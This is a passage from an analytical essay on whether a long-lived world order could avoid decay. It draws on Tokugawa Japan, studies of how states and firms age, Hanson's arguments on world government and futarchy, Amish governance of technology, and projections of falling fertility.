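The government fared worse than the economy. Its revenue came mainly from a tax on rice, and officials seldom updated the land surveys used to set it. According to Hall (2022), a student project at Hokkaido University, historians have found that farmers could therefore keep much of the gain from better harvests. The country grew richer while many lords sank into debt and cut their samurai's stipends. The shogunate repeatedly covered its own deficits by reducing the precious metal in its coins. Famine returned in the 1830s. In 1837 a former police official led an armed uprising in Osaka, and a reform programme in the early 1840s failed within two years.

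But some domains were recovering. Satsuma and Chōshū, two large south-western domains whose rulers had fought on the losing side in 1600, reorganised their finances in the 1830s and 1840s and later had money for modern weapons.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into the bay below Edo with four warships, two of them steamers. He delivered a letter asking Japan to open its ports and promised to return for an answer. The shogunate had warning from the Dutch and knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier, but it had no navy that could resist. When Perry came back in 1854 with a larger fleet, the shogunate agreed to open two ports. Treaties in 1858 opened more, fixed low tariffs and allowed foreigners accused of crimes to be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges.

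These concessions weakened the shogunate at home. Opponents accused it of failing in its basic duty as a military government and gathered around the emperor, who disliked the treaties. Foreign trade also pushed up prices, which hurt samurai on fixed stipends. The shogunate had asked the lords how to answer Perry, which encouraged them to expect a say in national policy.

The foreign threat then made the attendance system, the shogunate's main means of control, a liability. Lords who had spent half their revenue on processions and mansions could not also pay for ships and coastal guns. In 1862 the shogunate reduced attendance to 100 days in every three years and let the hostages go home. TheCollector's *How the Sankin-kotai System Used Financial Ruin and Hostages* dates the end of the system to that year. The change made it easier for the lords to defend the coast, but also to rebel.

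Chōshū and Satsuma at first wanted to expel the foreigners. After Western warships bombarded both domains, their leaders concluded that they needed Western weapons, and in 1866 they formed an alliance. Chōshū defeated an army the shogunate sent against it that year. The last shogun gave up his office in late 1867, and in January 1868 the allied domains proclaimed a government under the young Emperor Meiji. They won the civil war that followed, which lasted about eighteen months.

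Within a decade, the new leaders dismantled most of the order that the Tokugawa had worked to preserve. They replaced the domains with prefectures in 1871 and introduced conscription and a new land tax in 1873. In 1876 they ended the samurai's stipends and banned most people from wearing swords in public. They also built railways and sent officials abroad to study foreign institutions. They made these changes largely because they feared that Japan would lose its independence without a modern army and industry. This was not a post-human transition, since human beings still governed Japan, but it did end the Tokugawa order.

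### Internal decay or outside pressure

The timing suggests that outside pressure brought down the shogunate, which lasted 250 years before Perry arrived and 15 years afterwards. If a constant risk of collapse had given it an even chance of lasting 250 years, its chance of falling in any given 15 years would have been about 4%, so a coincidence is possible but unlikely. The risk may have been rising, as the debts and unrest of the 1830s suggest, which would make a coincidence more plausible. But the shogunate had already survived the famine of the 1780s, which was at least as severe, and its economy was still growing.

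Outside pressure does not fully explain the shogunate's collapse, because other governments survived such pressure for longer. The Qing dynasty in China lost a war to Britain in 1842 and remained in power for another seventy years. The shogunate was unusually vulnerable because it had never absorbed the domains, and two rival domains were ready to act when its methods of controlling them failed. Internal weakness probably explains much of the speed of the collapse, and perhaps who won. But the evidence gives no strong reason to expect that the shogunate would have collapsed in the 1860s, or that Japan would have changed as completely as it did, without steamships from abroad.

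For most of its history, the shogunate had almost no outside rivals, because the sea and the distance from Europe protected it. It kept the peace for two centuries, and people became slightly richer. This counts against the idea that a government without rivals must quickly decay. But two centuries is short for a managed future. Japan was also an imperfect test, because its domains still competed with each other for revenue and skilled people, and Dutch and Chinese books brought in foreign knowledge.

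A world government would face no foreign threat like Perry's fleet, but it would also have no foreign country like Britain to compare itself with, so its officials might never learn how much growth they had given up. The Meiji reformers could copy railways, armies and legal codes that already worked elsewhere, while reformers in a stagnant world state would have to invent their own. Such a state could leave its provinces enough independence to try different policies and learn from each other, but it would then risk being overthrown by them, as the shogunate was by the domains best able to reform Japan.

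## Whether old states decay, and whether a world government would

One shogunate cannot show whether governments generally weaken with age. If they do, a managed future would be increasingly likely to fail as it aged, even without a foreign threat. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of past states, and the economist Robin Hanson has asked whether a world government would decay too.

### How the risk of ending changes with age

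Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis in *The vulnerability of aging states*. Medical researchers use this method to study how the risk of death changes with age. Applied to states, it finds what share of those that reached a certain age ended soon afterwards. If 100 states reached their fiftieth year and four ended within the next decade, the risk at that age is 4% a decade. Repeating this for each age gives a curve, which is flat if age makes no difference.

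Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about 200 years after its founding and then stayed roughly constant. The pattern appeared in 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and again in Seshat, a historical database with records of 291 polities. In a popular account, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, reprinted in the Bangladesh Post, they add that the trend remained when they left out dynasties, which often end early because of succession disputes.

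An adult's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. Because the risk for states levels off instead, a few can last for millennia. The title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading, since states have no set age at which they end.

But even a small constant risk makes survival over very long periods extremely unlikely. An order meant to last a million years would need its risk to fall over time, and this study found no sign of that.

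The rise is more informative than the levelling off. Suppose half of all states face a constant risk of 1% a year and the other half 0.2%. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors has dropped to about 0.33%, although no single state has become safer. Since a mixture of strong and weak states lowers the average with age, a rising average means that at least some states are getting weaker, if the dates are right. The later plateau could mean that states stop weakening after two centuries, or that they keep weakening while the most fragile ones drop out.

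### Why states might weaken

Scheffer and colleagues propose four causes: environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) explains how these might work. Farming can exhaust the soil or fill it with salt while the population keeps growing. Wealth tends to collect in a small elite, which then makes decisions that suit itself and responds poorly to new dangers. Running a more complex society can also drain its resources, as Tainter argued. These explanations are plausible, but a survival curve uses only dates, so it cannot show which cause was responsible.

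Slower recovery from shocks would be more direct evidence of weakening. The Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. According to Resilience, each recovery was slower than the one before. This pattern fits the theory well, but the evidence comes from one region.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that the growing burden of administration can account for decline by itself. Their model describes an empire's territory, *x*, with one equation:

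rate of change of *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − e^(α*t*))

Here *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), *r* sets the speed of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden grows. Before the peak, e^(α*t*) is less than 1 and the empire expands. After the peak, it is greater than 1 and the empire shrinks by a larger fraction each year. The curve closely matches the territory of fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France.

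The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because every empire eventually shrinks under the equation, and Roman and colleagues fitted it to empires that had already shrunk. They also removed some sudden losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping. One was the loss of 90% of Portugal's empire between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil became independent in 1822.

Their evidence for the burden itself is also weak, because they measure it differently in each case. For Britain they use the number of colonial officials, which rose from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. More than half of that increase came after 1938, when the empire was already past its peak. For Nazi Germany they use the square root of national output, but Germany lost its conquests because Allied armies took them.

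### When a state begins and ends

All such studies depend on dates that historians dispute. Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, compiled the main database and describes it in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). He defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by coercion and impose rules on the population of a territory. The first and last years he gives for a state are "rough, critical dates" that often stand for decades of change. Where experts disagree, Kemp records the earliest and latest credible dates. He left out 30 polities, including the Maya and the Papal States, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states.

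A harder problem is that the database counts very different events as "endings", including the complete collapse of a society, Rome's change from republic to empire, and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. The Cambridge research centre CSER, which presents the database, warns users not to treat every ending as a disaster. It also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

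Tokugawa Japan ended in 1868 under the looser definition but not under the stricter one, because Japan stayed independent. The looser definition is closer to what matters for a managed future, since the Meiji reformers kept the country but discarded the Tokugawa order. But it counts successful reforms as well as failures, so a rising curve does not necessarily mean that life was getting worse.

The rules for inclusion might also make young states look safer than they were. Kemp requires a state's institutions to work without relying on the ruler's charisma, so the database might leave out a short-lived realm that fell apart when its conqueror died. Very short-lived states are also less likely to leave records. Either omission would lower the measured risk in the early decades and exaggerate the later rise.

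Kemp recounts an earlier study in which Arbesman analysed 42 empires from before AD 600 and found no effect of age. An empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. With so few empires, Arbesman could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, two studies with different results are weak evidence for a general law.

### Firms that do not age

There is far more data on companies. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, applied survival analysis to 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. The risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, and about half the companies disappeared within ten years. The result held across different kinds of business.

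Here too, much depends on the definitions. The study counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database, often years after its founding, and so missed many start-up failures. It counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. About 45% of these deaths were mergers and acquisitions, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8%. Many of the dead companies carried on inside other companies, much as a province may keep its officials and customs after a neighbour annexes it.

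A constant risk cannot fully explain why some firms last so long. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies faced a risk of about 10% a year, some 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies have lasted for centuries, including the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, which was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Either the risk falls for some firms as they age, or a few were much safer from the start, and sixty years of data are not enough to tell which.

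The companies at least show that organisations need not become more likely to end as they get older. But companies differ from states in many ways, and a world government would also lack the competitors and possible buyers that a listed company always has.

### Empires without strong rivals

Conquest ended many states. If age mainly makes a state easier to conquer, a world government could grow old safely, because no other state would be left to conquer it.

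Computer models of past empires give some reason to doubt this. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing neighbours annex about 70% of states, and the other 30% collapse from within. The larger a state becomes, the fewer neighbours can invade it and the more likely it is to end in an internal crisis. All the largest empires in the simulation end that way, and they do not last especially long.

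The internal crises in the simulation come from the assumption that the elite in a farming society keeps growing until there are too few positions for its members, who then fight over them. A world government with a stable population might avoid this, so the simulation does not prove that one would collapse, but it does show how an empire can escape conquest without lasting any longer.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state as factions that either accept their position or rebel at some cost. A little discontent is usually harmless, but it can bring the state down suddenly once political power is very unequal. In this model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data and checked the model by varying its assumptions, so the result is a possibility that historians could look for. If it is right, a world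 government might appear strongest shortly before it fell.

### Hanson's question about rot

In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson distinguishes systems that improve over time from systems that "rot", meaning they lose the ability to change. The Earth's biosphere accumulates innovations and spreads into new environments. Industries with many varied firms also tend to innovate and grow. But individual organisms decline and die, and Hanson thinks large software systems, legal codes and empires follow a similar course.

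His clearest mechanism comes from software. A program usually starts as a set of fairly separate parts. As programmers add features and adapt it to new machines, often in haste, the parts come to depend on each other. A change to the billing code can then break the login page, so every change takes more work and programmers make fewer of them. They can reorganise the program to restore some flexibility, but Hanson says the relief is temporary and owners almost always replace large systems in the end. Laws might become entangled in the same way, as each new rule refers to older ones and people arrange their affairs around all of them.

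Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to. The question applies even without a formal world government, because he thinks policy is already converging. Officials in different countries belong to the same international circles and are reluctant to depart from the consensus in areas like medicine, finance or nuclear power. If the consensus is wrong, few countries will try anything else.

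His examples vary a great deal in how well they support the analogy.

| Example | Evidence of change with age | How well it transfers to a world government |
|---|---|---|
| States and empires | Risk of ending rises for about 200 years in one large study, with uncertain dates | Closest match, but nearly all had rivals |
| Listed companies | Constant risk of ending; Hanson cites separate research that older firms grow more slowly | Suggests loss of vigour without a rising risk of death |
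| Large software systems | Hanson cites case studies of design decay | Clear mechanism, but programmers can start again from scratch |
| Legal codes | Historical examples only | Relevant, but nobody in this debate has measured it |
| Industries with few firms | Hanson cites economic studies of innovation | Concerns the number of competitors, not age |
| Organisms | Very well measured | Weak, because ageing has biological causes that governments lack |

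The evidence on industries is also less one-sided than Hanson implies. Both papers he cites on concentration examine the "inverted U", the hypothesis that innovation is greatest at moderate levels of competition and lower at either extreme. If the same is true of governments, a world could have too many of them competing.

A larger difficulty is that the two groups in Hanson's comparison overlap. The biosphere improves partly because organisms die and others take their place. An industry can flourish for a century while half its listed companies disappear every ten years. A group can progress while its members decay, as long as it has many members and new ones keep arriving. A world government would be the only member of its group, so nothing would be ready to replace it if it decayed. This lack of a replacement supports Hanson's worry better than any single analogy does, and it applies even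 if governments decay no faster than companies.

### Modular design and periodic simplification

Hanson ends by asking, without answering, whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, with few dependencies between their parts. A modular world government might run its courts, currency and pollution rules through separate bodies, so that it could replace one without disturbing the others. It could also let regions try different policies, as domains did in Tokugawa Japan.

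Modularity would address entanglement, but it would do much less about the other proposed causes of decay. Dividing a government into separate agencies does not stop an elite from capturing them, nor does it restore exhausted soil. Some problems also create dependencies that no design can remove. A limit on the world's population, for instance, would affect housing, pensions and migration whichever bodies managed them.

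The other option is periodic simplification. Hanson's example is the Roman emperor Justinian, who had the empire's laws reorganised and simplified in the sixth century. Napoleon later adapted that code and spread it across Europe. Both men had enough power to override people who benefited from the old rules, and Napoleon also had conquering armies. A world government would need a peaceful way to do the same, such as a constitution under which laws expire unless legislators renew them.

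Even successful reforms might only slow the decline. If an order faced a 5% risk of ending in its first century, 10% in its second, 15% in its third and so on, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 3%. A thorough reform every 200 years that returned the risk to 5% would raise that chance to about 46%. But even with these reforms, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be only about one in 2,500, because the average risk would never fall. For the order to last that long, each reform would have to leave it safer than the previous one did.

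Reform may also change what it is meant to save. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". That is more encouraging for someone who wants only peace and human rule to last than for someone who wants to preserve a particular constitution or way of life.

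### A world government that works too well

Hanson also has the opposite worry, that governments could become too competent. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that governments used to be too clumsy to run most of society, so they left most of it to competition. Competition between societies weeded out harmful customs. A more capable government could take over more of life and weaken that process, and society's culture could then drift into dysfunction.

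Hanson expects that if many societies adopted better government, those with harmful goals would decline faster and those with good goals would recover from earlier decline. He thinks this divergence would be useful in the long run, despite a painful transition. But the benefit depends on there being many societies, some of which choose well, whereas a single world government would make one choice for everybody.

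*Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, discusses that case. Hanson had worried that a world government might rot, destroy civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. He thought the danger was distant because existing forms of government work badly at large scales, so a world government built on them probably would not last long. He now worries more about a capable government with bad values. If it aimed to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while humanity lived comfortably and its population shrank towards extinction.

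Whether a competent government with mistaken goals is worse than a decaying one depends on what happens when the decaying one falls. If its provinces survive and try different policies, decay at least ends the mistake. If food supplies and public order everywhere depend on the central authority, its fall could be as disastrous as its success in pursuing those goals. The original choice of goals matters more when a government is competent, and this also applies to Bostrom's proposal for a single authority that would steer evolution.

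### Futarchy as a remedy

Hanson hopes to improve government through *futarchy*, a system he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets determine policies. Suppose voters want to raise average lifespan over the next 30 years, and someone proposes banning a pesticide. Traders bet on what lifespan will be if the ban passes, and separately on what it will be if the ban fails. If the prices imply 86 years with the ban and 85 without it, the ban becomes law. The market cancels and refunds the bets on the option that wasn't adopted. Traders who forecast well make money, which gives them a reason to look for evidence and expose wishful thinking.

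Futarchy could help with several of the causes of decay. An official who protects a useless rule has to persuade voters or colleagues, but in a futarchy he would also have to bet against people who profit from showing that the rule does harm. Hanson suggests giving a large futarchy a widely shared long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, such as spreading to the stars. Its markets would then favour policies that prevented collapse.

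Long-term goals are difficult to bet on, however. Few traders will wait 200 years to be paid, and a bet that civilisation will collapse is worthless if the collapse destroys the market. A futarchy could use short-term measures as substitutes, such as next year's birth rate or spending on research, but its policies might then improve those measures without advancing the long-term goals. Somebody also has to report the figures that settle the bets. A world government would have an interest in good results, and there would be no foreign statisticians to check them.

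Another objection, from a reader of Overcoming Bias, is that a government that pursues any single measure efficiently enough gradually removes the variety of aims and practices in society. If voters later found that they had chosen the wrong measure, they would have fewer alternatives left to try, and changing the bets would not restore the lost ones.

Above all, the markets would help choose policies, but voters would still set the goal. If voters preferred their own comfort to the survival of their descendants, a well-run futarchy would adopt the policies that kept the voters most comfortable.

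## The Amish, a community that chooses its technology

The Amish are Christians who live in rural North America, travel by horse and buggy, and decide together which modern inventions to use. They belong to the Anabaptist tradition, which baptises adults rather than infants, and take their name from Jakob Ammann, who led a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Their ancestors moved to America in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Unlike the Tokugawa shoguns, they have no army or closed coast, and they keep their managed way of life while living among neighbours who drive cars and own smartphones.

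The Amish were a community long before they began choosing their technology carefully. According to the website Peaceful Societies, many rural Amish used much the same tools as their neighbours until about a century ago. They began to examine each invention closely after cars, and then electricity, became common.

### How a district decides

The Amish have no headquarters or national leadership. Each district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, makes its own rules. These rules are called the *Ordnung*, German for "order", and cover clothing, leisure and technology. Members usually pass them on by word of mouth.

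A change often begins when one member tries something new. The online magazine UnHerd gives the example of a man who tires of axes and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may disapprove, but no rule forbids it yet. *You hold the whole world in your hand* (Nolt, 2015) describes what usually follows. Members discuss the matter informally, consider tradition and practical needs, and look at what nearby districts allow. Twice a year, before communion, they review the Ordnung, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for them, but he can delay a change or quietly ignore it while it spreads. The district may eventually accept the new tool, limit its use or ask the man to give it up.

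Members mainly ask how an invention would affect their life together. They worry that cars would scatter families and weaken local ties, and that television would bring in foreign values. They object to mains electricity because a house with power in every room can run any device, so the family has in effect accepted new devices before discussing them. Batteries and bottled gas let a district approve a refrigerator or a clock without approving everything else.

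Many districts also distinguish between using a technology and owning it. An Amish man may hire a driver but not buy a car, so he depends on someone else for every car ride. Rules are strictest in schools, somewhat looser in homes, and loosest on distant building sites.

The Amish have reversed some of their decisions about technology. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip on the lines had caused several quarrels. Families later shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. This is a better example of people giving up a technology than the story of Japan and the gun, although the Amish gave up only the phone in the home.

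Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and many districts might have accepted them if the phones had not later provided internet access. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a compromise in one settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. Each crew could share a "black-box phone", an ordinary telephone connected to the mobile network and powered from a vehicle. It was too bulky to carry, and other people could hear any conversation on it. Nolt visited districts in three states where members had given up their mobile phones for a similar device.

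### Baptism, shunning and rule-breaking

The Amish promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised as young adults. As Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* explains, a member who breaks a rule and refuses to confess first faces probation. If attempts at reconciliation fail, the congregation may vote to excommunicate him. Shunning usually follows, which means members will not eat at the same table as the offender or accept goods or rides from him. He can return if he confesses and changes his behaviour. Someone who leaves before baptism faces none of these penalties.

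Everyday enforcement is much looser. Ems often met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade them, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She argues that such cases reflect continuing negotiation within families and churches rather than hypocrisy. They might also be an early sign that the rule is failing, and it is hard to tell which while the negotiation continues. Ems also acknowledges the system's drawbacks, including little formal education, strict gender roles and the pain of shunning.

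### Growth and its limits

The Amish population of North America grew from 318,390 in 2017 to about 421,200 in June 2026, according to *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), a yearly estimate by Elizabethtown College's Young Center. The profile says the population doubles about every 20 years. Growth since 2017 has averaged 3.2% a year, which implies doubling in about 22 years. The population grew only 2.5% in the latest year, but the number of districts grew 5.5%, so the figures are too rough to show whether growth is slowing.

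Almost all Amish population growth comes from births. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. He and his colleagues found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years. *Amish fertility in the United States*, by Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, reports almost the same birth rate from a national survey and from Amish population records.

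High fertility and retention account for much of the community's resilience. If a couple has 6.1 children and 85% of them stay, about 5.2 remain Amish, so each generation is roughly 2.6 times as large as the last, ignoring early deaths. The population would hold steady even if only a third stayed. But if couples had two children each and the same share stayed, the community would shrink by 15% every generation, to about a fifth of its original size after ten generations.

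If the Amish population kept growing at 3.2% a year, it would reach about 890,000 in 2050, more than 9 million in 2126, 210 million in 2226 and nearly 5 billion in 2326. Such growth can't continue for long. The Amish live only in rural areas and already have trouble finding affordable farmland. Well before they became a majority, they would also begin to run short of non-Amish customers and drivers. These limits partly determine whether groups like theirs could inherit a shrinking society.

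Family size may change first. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* (Greksa, 2021) found that fertility in the Geauga settlement in Ohio fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014, although married women there still had 6.9 children on average. In Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018), the demographer Lyman Stone notes that Amish birth rates have tended to rise and fall with those of the United States. He attributes this partly to the business cycle, since the Amish have farms and firms that must make money.

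### What the outside world supplies

The Amish forbid military service and even self-defence, so their safety depends on soldiers and police who do not share their beliefs. They pay income, property and school taxes, as Elizabethtown College's *Government* explains. But they refuse Social Security, the state pension system, because they regard it as insurance and believe the church should care for its old people. The law exempts them from the tax that pays for it, although in 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend this exemption to Amish employers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Amish and Mennonites*.

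Their schools also depend on the courts. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade, when they are about 14. High school would have exposed them to outside values at the age when they were preparing to join the church. The Court relied partly on the long record of the Amish as a "self-sufficient segment of American society" and stressed that the exemption would not harm the children's health or materially damage the welfare of society.

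The Amish are self-sufficient only in a limited sense. Better nutrition, public health and modern medicine have lowered their death rates, as they have for other Americans, and Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the national average. An Amish district can also choose among technologies without having to produce them, because its members buy gas grills, shop tools and solar panels that other people invented and manufactured.

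### From farms to firms

Until the 1960s, most Amish families lived on farms. In some communities, fewer than 10% of households now earn their living mainly from farming. Elizabethtown College's *Occupations* describes this shift as the biggest change in Amish society in a century. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (1984) reports that only 31% of employed household heads in the Geauga settlement were still farmers in 1982, so the shift was already well advanced there. Amish people who don't farm now make furniture, build houses or work in factories that assemble recreational vehicles, and a few Amish businesses sell more than $5 million of goods a year.

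The community's success in keeping its children helped cause this change. Large families need more farms than the local land can provide, so young people go into business. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) links the land shortage to the growing use of smartphones and computers, because business owners have to reach customers who expect to order online. A rule that encourages large families therefore puts pressure on the rules about technology.

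Districts have responded differently to telephones. The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York won't speak into one, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade when Nolt wrote. Disagreements of this kind led to many schisms in the twentieth century.

Shetler and Anderson (2025) note in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* that stricter churches probably have more children on average than lenient ones. If those children also stay, stricter churches will make up a growing share of the Amish without persuading anyone to join. Shetler and Anderson's own study of 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio, found that living near church leaders was associated with larger families in some groups but not in others. The study compared households at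 one point in time, so it cannot show whether neighbours changed each other's behaviour or like-minded families settled near each other.

The method researchers use to count the Amish also makes their way of life look more stable than it is. The Young Center counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy. If a whole church voted to allow cars, its members would drop out of the figures, and the remaining Amish would look as faithful to the old rules as before. The forecast of nearly a million Amish by 2050, which Shetler and Anderson repeat, explicitly assumes that no very large group will break away this way.

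### Hanson's garden, world and wall

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson imagines people living in the "human quarter" of a vast alien city. The quarter is too small to supply all its needs, so its residents trade with aliens and work in organisations that aliens run. Hanson uses this example to divide the problems of any utopia into three. The *garden* is the life its members share, which depends on local details that outsiders can hardly understand. The *world* is the larger society, where the utopia takes part in politics but can't expect much influence. The *wall* is the set of rules for dealing with outsiders.

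Hanson thinks very different utopias could protect their ways of life from the outside world by similar means. His main suggestion is to pay outsiders for results. For example, a community could agree to pay a doctor for a cure without having to judge his methods or share his values. Hanson admits that such impersonal deals may not suit life inside the community.

The Amish arrangement resembles this in several ways. They sell furniture to outsiders and hire them as drivers without adopting their customs. Their wall also varies by setting, with different rules for the school, the home and the building site. When a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a family, a village and a nation would need different walls, Hanson replied that he meant "wall" abstractly and that walls might differ with scale.

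In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) develops Hanson's scheme into a typology that classifies cultures in a world with AGI by how well they reproduce themselves and how open their boundaries are. Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with fairly open boundaries, because completely closed strong cultures would trap their members, and one expansionist culture might absorb all the weak, open ones. The Amish are difficult to classify by openness because they admit goods but almost no television, and members can leave easily before baptism but not afterwards. A community may need separate controls on the movement of goods, media and people.

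### Why outsiders tolerate the Amish

Hanson's human quarter survives because the alien city usually keeps the peace and enforces some law, which he assumes rather than explains. The Amish likewise maintain their separation from within, through baptism, dress and discipline, but depend on American voters, judges and police to protect it from outside, much as the sea and other people's lack of ships once protected the Andaman Islanders.

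Outsiders have had several reasons to tolerate the Amish. The Constitution protects religion, and the schooling and tax exemptions have little effect on the country because only about one in a thousand Americans is Amish. The Amish seldom vote and generally avoid public office, so they don't threaten anyone's power. They also start businesses in rural areas where the population is otherwise flat or falling. Some of these reasons would weaken if there were 9 million Amish, since the exemptions would affect far more people.

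A dispute over vaccines has tested how far the state will tolerate Amish choices. New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, during a measles outbreak, and in 2022 it fined one Amish school $20,000. Amish parents and schools sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2025. The Christian Post's *Supreme Court revives Amish challenge to New York student vaccination requirement* reports that the court noted their isolation had not protected them from disease. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider, but in June 2026 the appeals court ruled against them again. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* quotes its finding that the burden "may be serious" but was not the kind of interference with a child's religious development that had decided *Yoder*.

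The plaintiffs then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the justices refused a similar request from a non-Amish father in Maine. That refusal suggests that an exemption is harder to win when outsiders believe it endangers them, though it doesn't decide the Amish case.

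An enclave in the distant future might have fewer protections than the Amish have today. Its neighbours might have changed so much that they no longer valued religious freedom or traditional furniture. Even if they still tolerated the enclave, its share of the world's resources could fall.

### From an enclave to a civilisation

The Amish are good evidence that people can refuse convenient technologies for about a century while surrounded by them, mostly through persuasion and social pressure. Their example also weakens the claim that the most productive way of life must win. But their way of life is still subject to selection. It spreads because they have many children, most of whom stay, and a community with equally careful rules but small families would probably have shrunk. The Amish are also well known partly because they survived, and a fair test would include the strict communities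 that did not.

A world order could not copy several things that keep the Amish stable. About 15% of those born Amish leave, which removes many of the people who would otherwise resist the rules, whereas dissenters in a world order would have nowhere to go. Amish churches that disagree can split, and groups founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, sometimes to resolve a conflict over leadership. A world government could not split and still govern the whole world. The Amish could also watch what smartphones did to their neighbours before deciding whether to accept the phones. If the whole world followed one Ordnung, somebody inside it would have to run the risky experiments, develop the vaccines and command the police, which outsiders now do for the Amish.

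## Shrinking populations, cultural drift and the end of growth

The larger society on which the Amish depend no longer has enough children to replace itself, and neither do most other rich countries. If the rest of the world follows, growth could end without a war, a plague or a tyrant, because each generation would have fewer people to come up with new ideas.

### How far fertility has fallen

Without migration, a population holds steady in the long run if women have about 2.1 children on average, or slightly more where many girls die before adulthood. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports United Nations figures showing that women worldwide had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and now have 2.3, and that more than half of all countries are below 2.1. It also gives the UN's projection that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to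 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its flagship projection in September 2026, puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate a decade earlier.

Newer estimates are mostly lower. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), puts world fertility at 2.2 in 2025 and notes that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is probably below replacement already, and Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056. The estimates differ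 partly because birth records are poor. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of world fertility, from 2.2 to 2.29, and cites a finding that birth registration across 194 countries was only 77% complete.

Over several centuries, the date of the peak matters less than whether fertility recovers afterwards. The UN expects some recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 44 populations that had fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023. The UN projects that 35 will still be below 1.5 in 2038, while the paper's model projects that all 44 will be. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound at most, with East Asia staying near 1 and only very religious societies sustaining 1.8.

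Chamie (2026), in *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic*, observes that years of policies to encourage births have not returned fertility to replacement level in the countries that tried them. He criticises governments for resisting immigration, but immigration can't raise the world's population.

### Jones's model of a shrinking world

Many people can use the same idea at once, so one inventor can make everybody richer. Most modern theories of growth therefore link rising incomes to the number of people looking for ideas. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what these theories imply when that number falls. In the simplest version of his model, Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population *N*, which shrinks at a constant rate η:

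growth rate of knowledge = α × *N*

*N* after *t* years = *N*₀ × e^(−η*t*)

Here *N*₀ is today's population and α measures how productive people are at finding ideas. If income grows in step with knowledge and is now growing at rate *g*, its growth rate after *t* years is *g* × e^(−η*t*). Adding up this growth over all future time gives a finite total:

total remaining gain in log income = *g* / η

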